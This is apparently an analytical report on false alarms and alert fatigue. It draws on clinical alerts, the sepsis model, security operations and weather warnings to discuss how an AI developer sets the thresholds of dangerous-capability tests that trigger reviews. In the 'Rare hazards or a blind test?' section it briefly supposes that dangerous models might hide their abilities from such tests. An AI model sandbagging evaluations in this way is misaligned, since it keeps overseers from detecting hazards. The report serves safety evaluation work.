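The two override rates are identical, although one doctor catches every dangerous prescription and the other almost none. To tell the doctors apart, a hospital needs someone to judge whether each alert was useful, preferably without knowing how the doctor responded. It can then calculate the override rate separately for useful and useless alerts.

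In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that doctors overrode about 53% of some 157,000 alerts. Reviewers who examined a sample of the overrides judged about 53% of them appropriate. They approved 92% of overrides of allergy alerts but only 12% of overrides of advice about patients with kidney problems. Two kinds of alert could therefore have similar override rates even though one needed removing and the other needed more attention from doctors.

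A doctor may wrongly override an alert for reasons other than fatigue, such as misunderstanding it, disagreeing with the guideline behind it or lacking an alternative drug. To show fatigue, researchers need evidence that the same doctor becomes less likely to act on equally useful alerts as the alerts accumulate. They would need to know how many alerts the doctor had already seen that day, how often the same alert had appeared before and how useful each alert was. The best test would vary the number of alerts at random while keeping the proportion of useful ones constant.

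In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the possible causes of alert fatigue without an experiment. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians. They reasoned that if clinicians were overloaded, they would accept fewer alerts when they had more patients, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts. If clinicians were instead becoming desensitised to repeated alerts, acceptance of a new alert should start high and then decline.

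The clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in the same visit, and about 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Workload had no clear effect, and responses to new reminders didn't decline over time. This counts against simple habituation, as the plant experiments did, and suggests that the number of alerts a clinician faces at once matters more than the number over a career.

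But the study can't show how much of the lower acceptance was a mistake. A clinician who has considered a reminder and rejected it has good reason to reject it again for the same patient a month later. Patients who set off many reminders in one visit are often sicker, and the clinician may be right to deal with something urgent before a routine screening reminder.

Ignoring alarms clearly causes harm in some cases. PSNet cites a newspaper investigation that attributed more than 200 deaths in five years to failures to respond properly to alarms on patient monitors. It also describes a teenager who received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic, largely because colleagues had advised the ordering doctor to "just ignore the alerts". In that case, neglect spread from one colleague to another, which the experiments could not test. Such cases can't show how common harmful overrides are, because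 nobody investigates the thousands of alerts that doctors dismissed correctly.

### A sepsis alarm that often told doctors what they already knew

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save lives. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells hospitals an AI model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays, and patients developed sepsis in about 7% of them. At the threshold tested, the model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis and 17% of those without, so about 12% of its alarms were true.

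That precision is close to the hypothetical developer's 16%, but the hit rate is far below the developer's 90%. The model would have missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising an alarm for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Doctors would have had good reason to discount its alarms, and a hospital that tried to cure their "fatigue" with training would have left the real problem, the model's poor accuracy, unfixed.

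*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) later measured how often the model scored a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not. The figure was 62% when the researchers counted all scores up to the point where a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. When they counted only scores from before doctors had begun treatment, it fell to 47%, no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they had ordered.

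A true alarm can be useless if someone has already acted on the danger. A doctor may dismiss a sepsis alert because the patient is already on antibiotics, just as an air traffic controller may not respond to an alert because they have already turned the aircraft. A log that records only what happened after the alert would count both as failures to respond. To judge a response fairly, a hospital also has to know what the doctor did before the alert.

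An alarm with a poor record in one setting can still be useful in another. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System in the Emergency Department Setting* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of a sepsis alert. Doctors and pharmacists could see the alert for one group of patients, but it stayed hidden for the other. Patients in the first group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the second. Patients arriving at an emergency department are new to the staff, so staff are more likely to learn something from an alert. Sending it to pharmacists also gave a second person a reason to act.

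Epic has since rebuilt the model and encouraged hospitals to train it on their own patients. The 2021 figures are therefore for an older version, and a hospital using the new one needs to measure the model's hit rate, precision and timing locally before interpreting doctors' overrides.

### What security analysts mean by a false positive

Evidence from computer security comes mostly from analysts' own accounts. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*. The number in the title reflects practitioners' impressions rather than a measured ratio. Many of the alarms they complained about were *benign triggers*, the paper's term for alarms where the detection rule worked as designed but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator running a tool that attackers also use.

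A benign trigger counts as a false alarm here because there was no attack, but an analyst needs different information to dismiss it than to dismiss a software error. For example, an analyst who knows that the administrator runs the tool every Tuesday can correctly close the alert in seconds. A new colleague who closes it just as quickly is guessing, but the log records both closures the same way.

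The interviews do contain signs of deterioration. Ndichu and colleagues, whose survey of alert screening draws on them, report that analysts felt they made worse decisions under a sustained stream of false positives. Analysts also coped by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming by severity or relying too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. An attacker who knows these habits can hide among the alerts nobody reads. Tornadoes don't adapt to inattention, so neglecting alerts may be more dangerous in security than weather studies suggest.

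Stronger evidence is scarce. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI tools for alert screening. Only a few tested a tool in a working security operations centre. Most used public datasets or simulations, which can show whether a program sorts alerts correctly but not whether a tired analyst trusts the result.

The survey's proposed measures would be poor at detecting fatigue. One is the fall in an analyst's accuracy during a shift. At the large operation where only 0.01% of alerts were linked to a true attack, an analyst who closed every alert unread would be right 99.99% of the time. Another measure is the share of harmless alerts that the analyst labels malicious, which for the same analyst would be zero, the best possible score. A centre would have to track the share of *real* attacks that analysts catch early and late in a shift, and collecting enough of them would take a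 long time.

### Why field and laboratory results differ

The findings disagree partly because the alarms studied were true at different rates. About 53% of the conflict alerts that Wickens and colleagues studied were true, well above the 25% at which people responded slowly in the experiment by Getty and colleagues. Based on the laboratory results, controllers should rarely neglect alerts at the facilities in the Wickens study, but often neglect them in a system where 99.4% of alerts are false. Some of the West African controllers, who had such a system, did suppress their alerts.

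Independent evidence is the most convincing explanation for the rest. Controllers can see the traffic, and some of the plant students could check a container. In both cases people rarely ignored real hazards, because they could check an alarm instead of simply obeying or ignoring it. Many residents also look for confirmation when they hear a tornado warning, and 55% of Lim and colleagues' respondents said that after a false alarm they would seek more information before acting on another warning. Checking probably keeps some people from ignoring warnings, but it takes time they may not have in a tornado.

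Training and accountability aren't enough on their own. Doctors train for years and answer for their mistakes, yet in one study reviewers judged almost half of their alert overrides inappropriate. The controllers who suppressed their alerts were also professionals. According to PSNet, cockpit designers restrict alerts to highly consequential ones, while hospital software generates large numbers of alerts. Pilots may respond better than doctors largely because their alarms are better.

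High stakes don't guarantee attention, because an alarm's importance to a person depends on the stakes multiplied by the chance that it concerns them. Suppose, for illustration, that a tornado that arrives as forecast hits one in 100 homes in the warned area. If 75% of warnings are false, each household has a 0.25% chance of being hit per warning, and if 85% are false, the chance is 0.15%. Both figures are so small that residents could hardly notice the difference from experience, which may be another reason why it is hard to find an effect of the official false-alarm ratio in surveys.

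People in the field also learn how reliable an alarm is more slowly than the students did. The plant students knew their alarm's exact record, while residents get two or three warnings a year and often never find out what happened. Reviewers at the hypothetical developer would fall in between, with about 23 alarms a year and a written finding after each one, and would probably know their false-alarm ratio far better than residents know theirs. Controllers have an independent view of the hazard, which seems to protect them from the cry-wolf effect. Reviewers might have no such view until they began the review, so anyone who skipped or skimmed it would lose that evidence.

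## How should the threshold change when reviewers respond less after false alarms?

If false alarms make reviewers less responsive, the threshold should usually be higher than the cost–loss ratio, because a low threshold weakens the response to every alarm, including the true ones. How much higher depends on how quickly reviewers become less responsive, and nobody has measured that for teams that review AI systems. If people doubt the motives of whoever raises the alarm, changing the threshold may help little.

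### A response that improves as the threshold rises

Roulston and Smith add *q*, the chance that people act on a warning, to the cost–loss rule. People who ignore the warning face the same expected loss as if nobody had warned them.

A weak response justifies a higher threshold only if raising the threshold leads people to act on a larger share of warnings. If people act on half of all warnings regardless of the threshold, the best threshold is still the cost–loss ratio, because the ignored warnings do no harm in this model and the others are worth acting on in the same cases as before.

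In the simplest version of the model, forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Let *p* now stand for the threshold, the lowest probability at which a warning goes out, and *c* for the cost–loss ratio. The average cost, as a fraction of the loss *L*, is then:

average cost = 1/2 + *q* × *c* × (1 − *p*) − *q* × (1 − *p*²) ÷ 2

The first term is the average loss without any warnings, the second is what people spend on acting, and the third is the loss they prevent. Roulston and Smith then assume that *q* = *p*, so that people act on 10% of warnings if the threshold is 10% and on all of them if warnings go out only when the hazard is certain. The cost is lowest when:

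*p* = (2*c* + √(4*c*² − 6*c* + 3)) ÷ 3

For a very small *c*, the best threshold is about 58%. The cost–loss ratio, which alone determined the threshold under the simple rule, now has little influence. The best threshold is 58% when *c* is 0.01, 59% when it is 0.1 and 67% when it is 0.5.

Roulston and Smith note that the UK's Met Office used a threshold of about 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. That looks far too high under the simple rule, since severe weather can do much more damage than precautions cost. They suggest that imperfect compliance might justify it. But the evidence is weak, because it is only a match between one agency's threshold and the result of the simplest possible assumption, and their own fuller model makes the justification look even weaker.

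### How much the shape of the response matters

The fuller model replaces *q* = *p* with *q* = *p*^λ, where λ (lambda) measures how intolerant people are of false alarms. If λ is 0, people act on every warning. If λ is small, they act on most warnings until the threshold gets very low. If λ is large, they ignore nearly every warning that isn't certain.

The figures in the table come from the cost formula above, with *c* set to 0.01 and forecasts evenly spread. The third row uses a different curve, in which people match their response to the share of warnings that are true, as most of the students did in the cockpit-alarm experiment by Bliss and colleagues.

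| How people respond | Response at a 1% threshold | Best threshold | Response at the best threshold | Cost saved by moving to it | Cost that remains, compared with having no warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act (λ = 0) | 100% | 1% | 100% | None | 2% |
| Mildly intolerant (λ = 0.2) | 40% | 30% | 79% | 52% | 30% |
| Match the share of true warnings | 50% | 34% | 67% | 18% | 42% |
| *q* = *p* (λ = 1) | 1% | 58% | 58% | 37% | 62% |

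Roulston and Smith found the largest saving when users were mildly intolerant of false alarms. In that case, a threshold 30 times the cost–loss ratio cuts the expected cost by more than half. But even the best threshold leaves people much worse off than if they had acted on every warning.

The curve *q* = *p* also assumes a larger drop in response than most of the laboratory evidence shows. With evenly spread forecasts, a 10% threshold produces warnings that are true 55% of the time, yet under this curve people act on only a tenth of them. The plant students who couldn't check their alarms responded to more than a tenth even when only 10% of alarms were true. Under the milder curve, with λ at 0.2, people act on 63% of warnings at the same threshold, which is more plausible. Anyone taking a threshold from this model should therefore start nearer 30% than 58%, and only if forecasts are evenly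 spread.

Raising the threshold saves little when hazards are rare. Roulston and Smith also tried a spread of forecasts in which high probabilities are uncommon. If a hazard is present in 10% of cases under that spread, only about one forecast in 400 reaches 60%. They estimate that a 60% threshold for extreme weather would imply a λ of perhaps more than 3, meaning users are very intolerant of false alarms. In that case, raising the threshold from the cost–loss ratio to its best value reduces the expected cost by less than 5%, because these users respond only to near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever occur.

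The saving also shrinks as acting becomes more expensive. It is at most about 30% when *c* is 0.1 and small for every kind of user when *c* is 0.5. A higher threshold therefore helps most when precautions are cheap, confident warnings are fairly common and people are only somewhat impatient with false alarms. A team that reviews AI systems for rare, severe harm clearly meets the first condition, probably fails the second and may or may not meet the third.

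### The three thresholds with weaker reviews

The hypothetical developer's three thresholds show the same effect without a curve. Suppose letting one hazard through is as bad as conducting 500 reviews. When reviewers caught everything the test flagged, the lax threshold was the best of the three. Now suppose they catch 95% of flagged hazards at the strict threshold, 85% at the middle one and 50% at the lax one (all invented figures), because they have grown used to finding nothing.

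| Threshold | Hazards never flagged a year | Hazards flagged but overlooked a year | Total that get through | Total cost with weaker reviews | Total cost with perfect reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1.20 | 0.14 | 1.34 | 677 | 607 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.94 | **493** | 223 |
| Lax | 0.08 | 1.96 | 2.04 | 1,102 | **122** |

The middle threshold is now the best choice, and the lax one has gone from best to worst. The lax threshold would still be best only if reviewers caught more than about 81% of the hazards it flagged.

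With these catch rates, no harm is severe enough to justify the lax threshold. When the harm is very large, the best threshold is the one at which reviewers stop the largest share of all hazards. That share, the hit rate multiplied by the catch rate, is about 67% at the strict threshold, 77% at the middle one and 49% at the lax one. Because the lax threshold lets through the most hazards, the case against it gets stronger as the harm increases. Under the simple rule, by contrast, a severe enough harm always justifies a lower threshold.

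A developer can use the same multiplication to quickly test any proposal to lower a threshold. Moving from middle to lax raises the hit rate from 90% to 98%, a relative gain of about 9%. If the catch rate falls from 85% to below about 78%, a relative drop of more than 8%, the move lets more hazards through. A drop in the catch rate can easily cancel a small gain in sensitivity, which is a reason to be wary of lowering a threshold that already flags nine hazards in ten.

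### What a higher threshold gives up

Raising the threshold treats the poor response as fixed and accepts more unflagged hazards in exchange for more attentive reviews. Improving the response would often save more. A developer with a 50% catch rate at the lax threshold saves 609 units a year by moving to the middle one. Keeping the lax threshold and getting reviewers to catch everything would save 980. No developer will achieve a perfect response, but a catch rate above 81% would still save more than moving, as long as the improvement cost little. Mackie argues that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond as well to the next warning. If so, some of the improvement would cost very little.

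The harm from a higher threshold also comes before the benefit. The developer stops flagging some hazards on the first day, but reviewers will become more attentive only once they notice that a larger share of alarms are true. If the catch rate stayed at 50% for the first year after the move to the middle threshold, losses that year would total about 1,123 units, slightly more than under the lax one. A manager who judged the change after a year could reasonably but wrongly conclude that it had failed.

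Roulston and Smith say the relationship between threshold and response is "poorly understood". They suggest that it may depend on recent false alarms, in which case the best threshold would change over time. They also note that people influence one another, for example when they decide whether to evacuate by watching their neighbours, so a curve measured on individuals might be wrong for a group. The evidence that people respond less when false alarms are more common is stronger than the evidence for the shape of the curve. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots did a tracking task while a cockpit display warned them of nearby traffic, and the experimenters varied the alert threshold. The pilots complied less as the system became more prone to false alerts. They also did better at the tracking task, presumably because they gave the alerts less attention.

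Another way to get a response curve is to work out how a sensible person would behave. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) models an authority that receives an imperfect signal of a threat and decides whether to order an evacuation. The person who gets the order can't see the signal but knows roughly how accurate it is, and uses the cost–loss rule to decide whether to leave.

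A person who reasons like this obeys every order while precision is above their personal cut-off and none once it drops below. In a group whose members have different cut-offs, the overall response would still decline gradually as precision fell. But suppose the hypothetical developer's reviewers all put real effort into an alarm only if it has at least a 10% chance of being true. They would take the middle threshold's alarms seriously, since 16% are true, and dismiss the lax threshold's, of which about 5% are. A manager who saw no decline in response after two small cuts in the threshold therefore couldn't assume that a third would be safe.

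Rigos and colleagues also identify a reason to raise the threshold even if compliance doesn't depend on it. Giving an order costs something in police time and emergency services, whether or not anyone obeys. Write *w* for the cost of evacuating, *k* for the cost of giving the order, *r* for the chance that people leave and *D* for the harm that leaving prevents. The authority should give the order when:

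probability of a threat > (*w* + *k* ÷ *r*) ÷ *D*

If *w* and *k* are both 1 and *D* is 100, the cut-off is 2% when everyone obeys, 3% when half do and 11% when a tenth do. Roulston and Smith's model has no cost like *k*, so a constant level of disobedience made no difference there. A developer incurs such a cost if it halts a product launch whenever an alarm sounds, before any reviewer has looked at it. Rigos and colleagues recommend improving the detection of threats rather than adjusting the orders, because better detection can prevent large losses from the cry-wolf effect. They also see benefits in announcing drills, so that people don't mistake a drill for a warning.

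### Stating the probability instead

Roulston and Smith don't recommend that forecasters raise their thresholds. They expect many forecasters to feel uncomfortable adjusting a forecast to compensate for how people will react, and they think a forecaster who can't justify such an adjustment openly should issue only probabilities. Each user can then apply their own cost–loss ratio, and the forecaster doesn't have to guess how patient users are.

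Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested whether probabilities work better than plain advice. In each of 100 rounds, the 240 students in the main study could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The cost was 75 tokens for half of the students and 25 for the other half. All knew that the loss would occur in half of the rounds on average, so without further information it made sense to take the risk when the cost was 75 and to pay when it was 25. Each student saw either the probability of a loss in each round, advice on what to do, both, or neither. The advice always recommended the choice with the lower expected cost.

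| Share of best choices when the forecast called for... | Probability only | Advice only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Departing from the usual choice (cost of 75)** | 88% | 62% | 82% |
| **Departing from the usual choice (cost of 25)** | 94% | 68% | 91% |
| **Keeping to the usual choice (cost of 75)** | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| **Keeping to the usual choice (cost of 25)** | 78% | 87% | 83% |

The first row is the closest to an alarm, because the usual choice is to do nothing and the advice is to pay to avoid a loss. Students who saw only advice ignored it 38% of the time. They had little reason to, because the probabilities seem to have been evenly spread, which would make the advice to pay right about seven times in eight. Few alarms for rare hazards are anywhere near that accurate.

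In every format, earlier mistaken forecasts made students less willing to depart from their usual choice. Bolton and Katok count any forecast that pointed to the wrong choice in hindsight as a false alarm, including a reassuring forecast followed by a loss, which is usually called a miss. They estimate that each additional mistake lowered the odds of departing from the usual choice, when the forecast called for it, by about 5% if students saw the probability and about 9% if they saw only advice. Showing the probability therefore reduces the cry-wolf effect but doesn't eliminate it. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a story posted on an internet forum, has the villagers still call the boy an alarmist because he "said there was a wolf and there was not".

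In a second study, with 118 students, Bolton and Katok explained the rule behind the advice. The explanation slightly weakened the cry-wolf effect but didn't significantly increase the share of best choices. This suggests that telling reviewers how the developer set its threshold won't do much on its own. It doesn't refute Mackie, who is concerned with explaining a particular false alarm after it happens.

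A developer that reports a probability with each alarm still needs a trigger. It makes sense for weather forecasters to let people decide for themselves how to act on a probability, because forecasters serve thousands of people with different costs and losses. A developer has one set of models and one budget for reviews, and a trigger is useful because it removes the choice about whether to start a review. The alarm could still come with a statement such as "about one in six alarms at this level is true, and a review is worthwhile at one in 100". Reviewers would then at least know that five false alarms in a row are normal.

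### When people doubt the sender's motives

So far we have assumed that the sender is honest and that false alarms come from imperfect signals. Real senders have reputations and interests, which affect what they report and how others interpret it.

Across ten studies with 5,342 participants, *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely but large-scale risks because they fear that, if nothing happens, others will see them as alarmist and blame them for wasted resources. Wherever a trigger depends on a person speaking up, the threshold in use may therefore already be higher than the one in the policy. A developer that raised the official threshold to protect its reviewers' attention would then be raising the threshold in use even further.

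An agency can also distort its warnings to protect its influence over later ones. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang, 2020) models a public agency, such as the World Health Organization, that has private early information about a series of threats. Its reputation is how accurate others believe that information to be. In the model, the agency plays down threats when its reputation is low, sometimes exaggerates them when its reputation is high, and reports everything it knows only when its reputation is moderate. When it stays silent, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing or was protecting its reputation. If a developer quietly raised its threshold after embarrassing false alarms, its board would face the same uncertainty.

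When the threat comes from a person, that person can have an interest in how others respond to alarms. Bakshi and Pinker (2018) model terrorists who postpone an attack because of a warning in *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations*. The public sees no attack, assumes the warning was a false alarm and responds less to the next one. In their model, this can lead either to long periods of continuous warning or to more attacks at lower warning levels. They recommend deciding on warnings separately from security deployments.

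An attacker might also wait on purpose, so that false alarms make defenders trust warnings less. But Kolb and Conitzer (2020), in *Crying about a strategic wolf*, find that this can help the defenders. An expert who knows that false alarms will accumulate is less tempted to exaggerate, so the decision-maker has more reason to believe the expert's warnings. These results apply to alarms about intruders and people who misuse AI models, but not to tests of whether a model has a dangerous ability, unless the model can deliberately hide that ability.

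Competition between AI developers creates a different reason to doubt warnings, because a warning that persuades a rival to slow down also helps its sender. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes two laboratories with private early-warning systems. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. Both can get stuck with thresholds for action that are too high because they fear falling behind, and then even compelling warnings produce no joint response. A laboratory that discloses evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe can also destroy trust in shared evidence generally.

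The two-laboratory model's premises are realistic enough. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) observes that the laboratories have spent years warning of extraordinary danger while their business has grown, which gives sceptics an obvious reason to discount the warnings. But the model is theoretical and can't show how much real rivals discount each other's warnings.

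A simpler calculation, separate from that model, shows why a higher threshold does so little for a sender whom others distrust. Suppose a rival laboratory hears that one of the hypothetical developer's versions has set off an alarm, and suppose the rival knows the test's hit rate, its false-alarm rate and the 2% base rate. It also suspects that the developer might announce an alarm even when the test had stayed silent. The table gives the chance of a real hazard that the rival should infer from the announcement:

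| Chance that the developer would announce an alarm after a silent test | Inferred chance of a hazard at the middle threshold | Inferred chance of a hazard at the strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 42% |
| 20% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.3% |

If the rival trusts the developer completely, moving to the strict threshold makes an alarm far more convincing. But if the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer would invent an alarm, the developer would miss more hazards and gain almost no credibility, because most of the false alarms the rival worries about would be invented rather than caused by test errors.

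The two-laboratory model suggests verification instead, because a warning is most credible there when rivals are close to being able to check the evidence themselves. In the table, a rival that could run the test on the flagged version would move to the top row, whatever it thought of the developer's motives. This would be hard to arrange, because the developer would have to give an unreleased model to the competitor with the most to gain from examining it.

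## What should a run of false alarms teach about the threshold?

A well-set trigger for a rare hazard produces runs of ten false alarms by chance, so such a run often doesn't support the conclusion that the trigger is badly set or that the hazard is less likely than managers thought. Managers may draw these conclusions anyway and want to raise the threshold, even if their reviewers still take every alarm seriously.

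### How long a run should surprise anyone

If a share *p* of alarms is true and each alarm is independent of the others, the chance that the next *n* alarms are all false is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For the hypothetical developer's three thresholds, and for a trigger whose alarms are true only 1% of the time, this gives:

| Trigger | Precision | Next 10 all false | Next 20 all false | Next 50 all false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
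| Strict threshold | 42% | 0.5% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Middle threshold | 16% | 19% | 3.4% | 0.02% |
| Lax threshold | 4.8% | 61% | 38% | 9% |
| Barely worthwhile trigger | 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

The middle threshold is the best of the three if a miss is as bad as 100 reviews, but there is a 19% chance that its next ten alarms will all be false. It raises about 23 alarms a year, so a run of false alarms has many chances to start. The chance of at least one run of ten or more is about 54% in one year and over 99% in five years. A manager who planned to raise the threshold after ten consecutive false alarms would probably do so within a year, even if nothing was wrong with it.

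Twenty false alarms in a row would be better evidence that precision is below 16%, but low precision may not be a reason to raise the threshold. For example, if a miss is as bad as 500 reviews and reviewers catch everything, the lax threshold is the best choice, even though it has a 9% chance of producing 50 false alarms in a row.

### Rare hazards or a blind test?

Suppose the run goes on for so long that chance is no longer a good explanation. Hazardous versions may be rarer than the developer assumed, or the test may be failing to flag them. The developer's alarm log would look almost the same in both cases:

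| | Base rate is 0.2%, not 2% | Hit rate is 9%, not 90% |
|---|---|---|
| **True alarms a year** | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| **False alarms a year** | 20.0 | 19.6 |
| **Misses a year** | 0.04 | 3.64 |

If hazards are rare, the developer is safer than it thought and can raise the threshold. But the test might instead miss nearly every hazardous version, for example because dangerous models hide their abilities. Raising the threshold would then make things slightly worse, though the drop in alarms would look like an improvement. The developer can't tell these cases apart by counting false alarms, because they differ in how many of the versions that raised no alarm are hazardous.

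### What twenty false alarms should do to an estimate

The developer can still ask how likely the next alarm is to be true. Suppose it starts out thinking that about one alarm in ten is true but isn't sure. A *Beta(1, 9) distribution* is a standard way to describe such a belief. It has an average of 10% and carries as much weight as ten earlier alarms, one of them true. After some alarms have come in, Bayes' theorem gives:

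chance that the next alarm is true = (1 + true alarms) ÷ (10 + all alarms)

After 20 false alarms and no true ones, the estimated chance of a true alarm is 1 ÷ 30, or about 3.3%. The estimate has fallen by two-thirds, but a review is still worthwhile at any chance above 1% if a miss is as bad as 100 reviews. The estimate drops below 1% only after more than 90 false alarms in a row, which would take about four years at the middle threshold.

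The starting belief matters a great deal when there are no true alarms to learn from:

| Starting belief | Average at the start | After 20 false alarms | False alarms needed to fall below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 3.3% | 91 |
| Beta(10, 90), a firmer belief in 10% | 10% | 8.3% | 901 |
| Beta(1, 1), every precision equally likely | 50% | 4.5% | 99 |
| Beta(½, ½), another common "neutral" choice | 50% | 2.4% | 50 |

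One of the two neutral beliefs requires twice as many false alarms as the other. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn about such conflicts and recommend a starting belief that uses all the available information. They compare this approach with the Rule of Three, which takes 3 ÷ *n* as an approximate upper 95% confidence bound when *n* trials have produced no events.

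The Rule of Three gives an upper bound of 15% after 20 false alarms and 1% after 300. Winkler and colleagues think that using such a bound as the estimate, as a cautious developer might, can backfire in later calculations, and they prefer candid estimates to conservative ones. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several such bounds. If the developer wants to be cautious because misses are so bad, it should reflect that in the loss it assigns to a miss, which the cost–loss rule already takes into account.

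### When old alarms say little about new ones

The calculation treats all 20 alarms as false and as equally relevant to the next one. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI models. Earlier alarms concerned weaker systems, and some of the harmless outcomes may have been near misses or harms that a safeguard averted. Starting from Beta(1, 9), the estimate changes as follows:

| How the developer reads the 20 alarms | Chance that the next alarm is true |
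|---|---|
| All false and fully relevant | 3.3% |
| Eight unresolved and left out | 4.5% |
| All false, but each counts half because the models were weaker | 5.0% |
| One was a real hazard | 6.7% |
| Two were real hazards | 10% |

Two misclassified alarms out of 20 are enough to cancel everything the developer had learned. Carefully rechecking a few old cases may therefore be more useful than another year of alarms.

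Discounting old alarms can have an even larger effect over time. Suppose the developer halves the weight of each alarm every year. At 23 alarms a year, an endless run of false alarms never counts as more than about 46 alarms, so the estimate never falls below about 1.8%. Under this rule no record could justify dropping the reviews, which is reasonable if models change that fast. But anyone who wants to keep a useless trigger could choose a discount that protects it.

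### Can a warner ever be wrong?

*Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, defends repeated warnings about a growing risk. In its example, a doctor tells a patient that nobody knows whether 100 mg of an experimental drug is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning at 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. The patient now thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The safe doses did not refute the warnings, because the doctor never claimed that any particular dose would kill.

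Alexander also shows how little a few quiet episodes should change someone's mind. If two theories start out equally likely, and one gives a 2% chance of disaster at each step while the other gives none, the first is still 48.5% likely after three steps without a disaster. Similarly, the boy in the internet parable who cried "5% chance of wolf" should have expected about a 90% chance that his first two alarms would both be false.

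On her blog, World Spirit Sock Puppet, Katja Grace defends frequent false alarms with the same logic as the cost–loss rule. She worries that people who see real risks from AI keep quiet because they expect only one chance to raise an alarm.

But this reasoning can excuse a warner forever. Someone who says "it might be this time" before every release can't be proved wrong, even if they are exaggerating. Grace concedes that nobody should give an alarmist "plausible deniability for arbitrarily many alarms". Alexander replies by limiting his argument to risks that rise until the event is almost certain, such as the risk from a drug as the dose increases. He contrasts these with a pundit who predicts before every election that one party will abolish democracy. The chance doesn't grow with each election, so her failed predictions should count against her, quickly if she claimed a 98% chance and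 slowly if she claimed 2%.

AI models fit the first pattern only partly. Their abilities accumulate, but the chance that a new version is hazardous also depends on safeguards, which may improve too. A developer can't assume that the risk is rising just because its models are becoming more capable.

If a warner states a probability, a run of false alarms can show that it is too high, although this can take a long time. If someone gives a 50% chance before each alarm, five false alarms in a row would happen only about 3% of the time, so their estimates would already look doubtful. An estimate of 5% would look similarly doubtful only after 59 false alarms, and an estimate of 1% only after 299. A warner who believes the risk is rising should say by how much, so that others can check the whole series of estimates.

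Grace proposes collecting track records and scoring them, but scores work less well for rare events. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. If five of 100 warnings prove true, a forecaster who always said 5% gets 0.0475 and one who always said 1% gets 0.0491. Their scores differ by only about 3%, even though the two forecasters would disagree about whether many reviews are worthwhile. People who issue warnings could build a more informative record by also predicting things that happen often, such as the next model's test scores.

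### Near misses that reassure

People don't usually update by formula, and they seem to consistently treat near misses too much like successes. Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure or a near miss. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, although only luck had prevented a failure.

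In a later experiment in the same paper, participants made daily operating decisions using estimates of wheel damage. Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the failure data but gave only one group a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option. They felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If reviewers behave the same way, a written estimate would help, because it would show when a decision no longer matched the reviewer's own estimate of the risk.

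The details of a near miss affect how people interpret it. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants faced a hurricane threat. Those who had read about an earlier near miss without damage were less likely to protect themselves than those who had read nothing. A near miss with obvious damage did not have this effect. The difference came from general optimism rather than a greater willingness to take risks. An article on PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk website, calls near misses "resilient" when they seem to show that a system can cope and "vulnerable" when people see them as disasters that almost happened.

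These experiments used hypothetical cases, and studies of real experience are less consistent. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a paper on farm safety in Ireland, cites some studies in which farmers became more careful after a near miss and others in which they took more risks. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes research on aftershock warnings after California's Loma Prieta earthquake. Residents who had little damage from the first shock tended to expect little harm from later ones.

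If near misses are logged only as "no harm", they all look like evidence of resilience, and the log may leave out the most informative cases. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports an analysis of two decades of problems on unmanned NASA flights, in which near misses were less likely to be reported when the agency put less emphasis on safety.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

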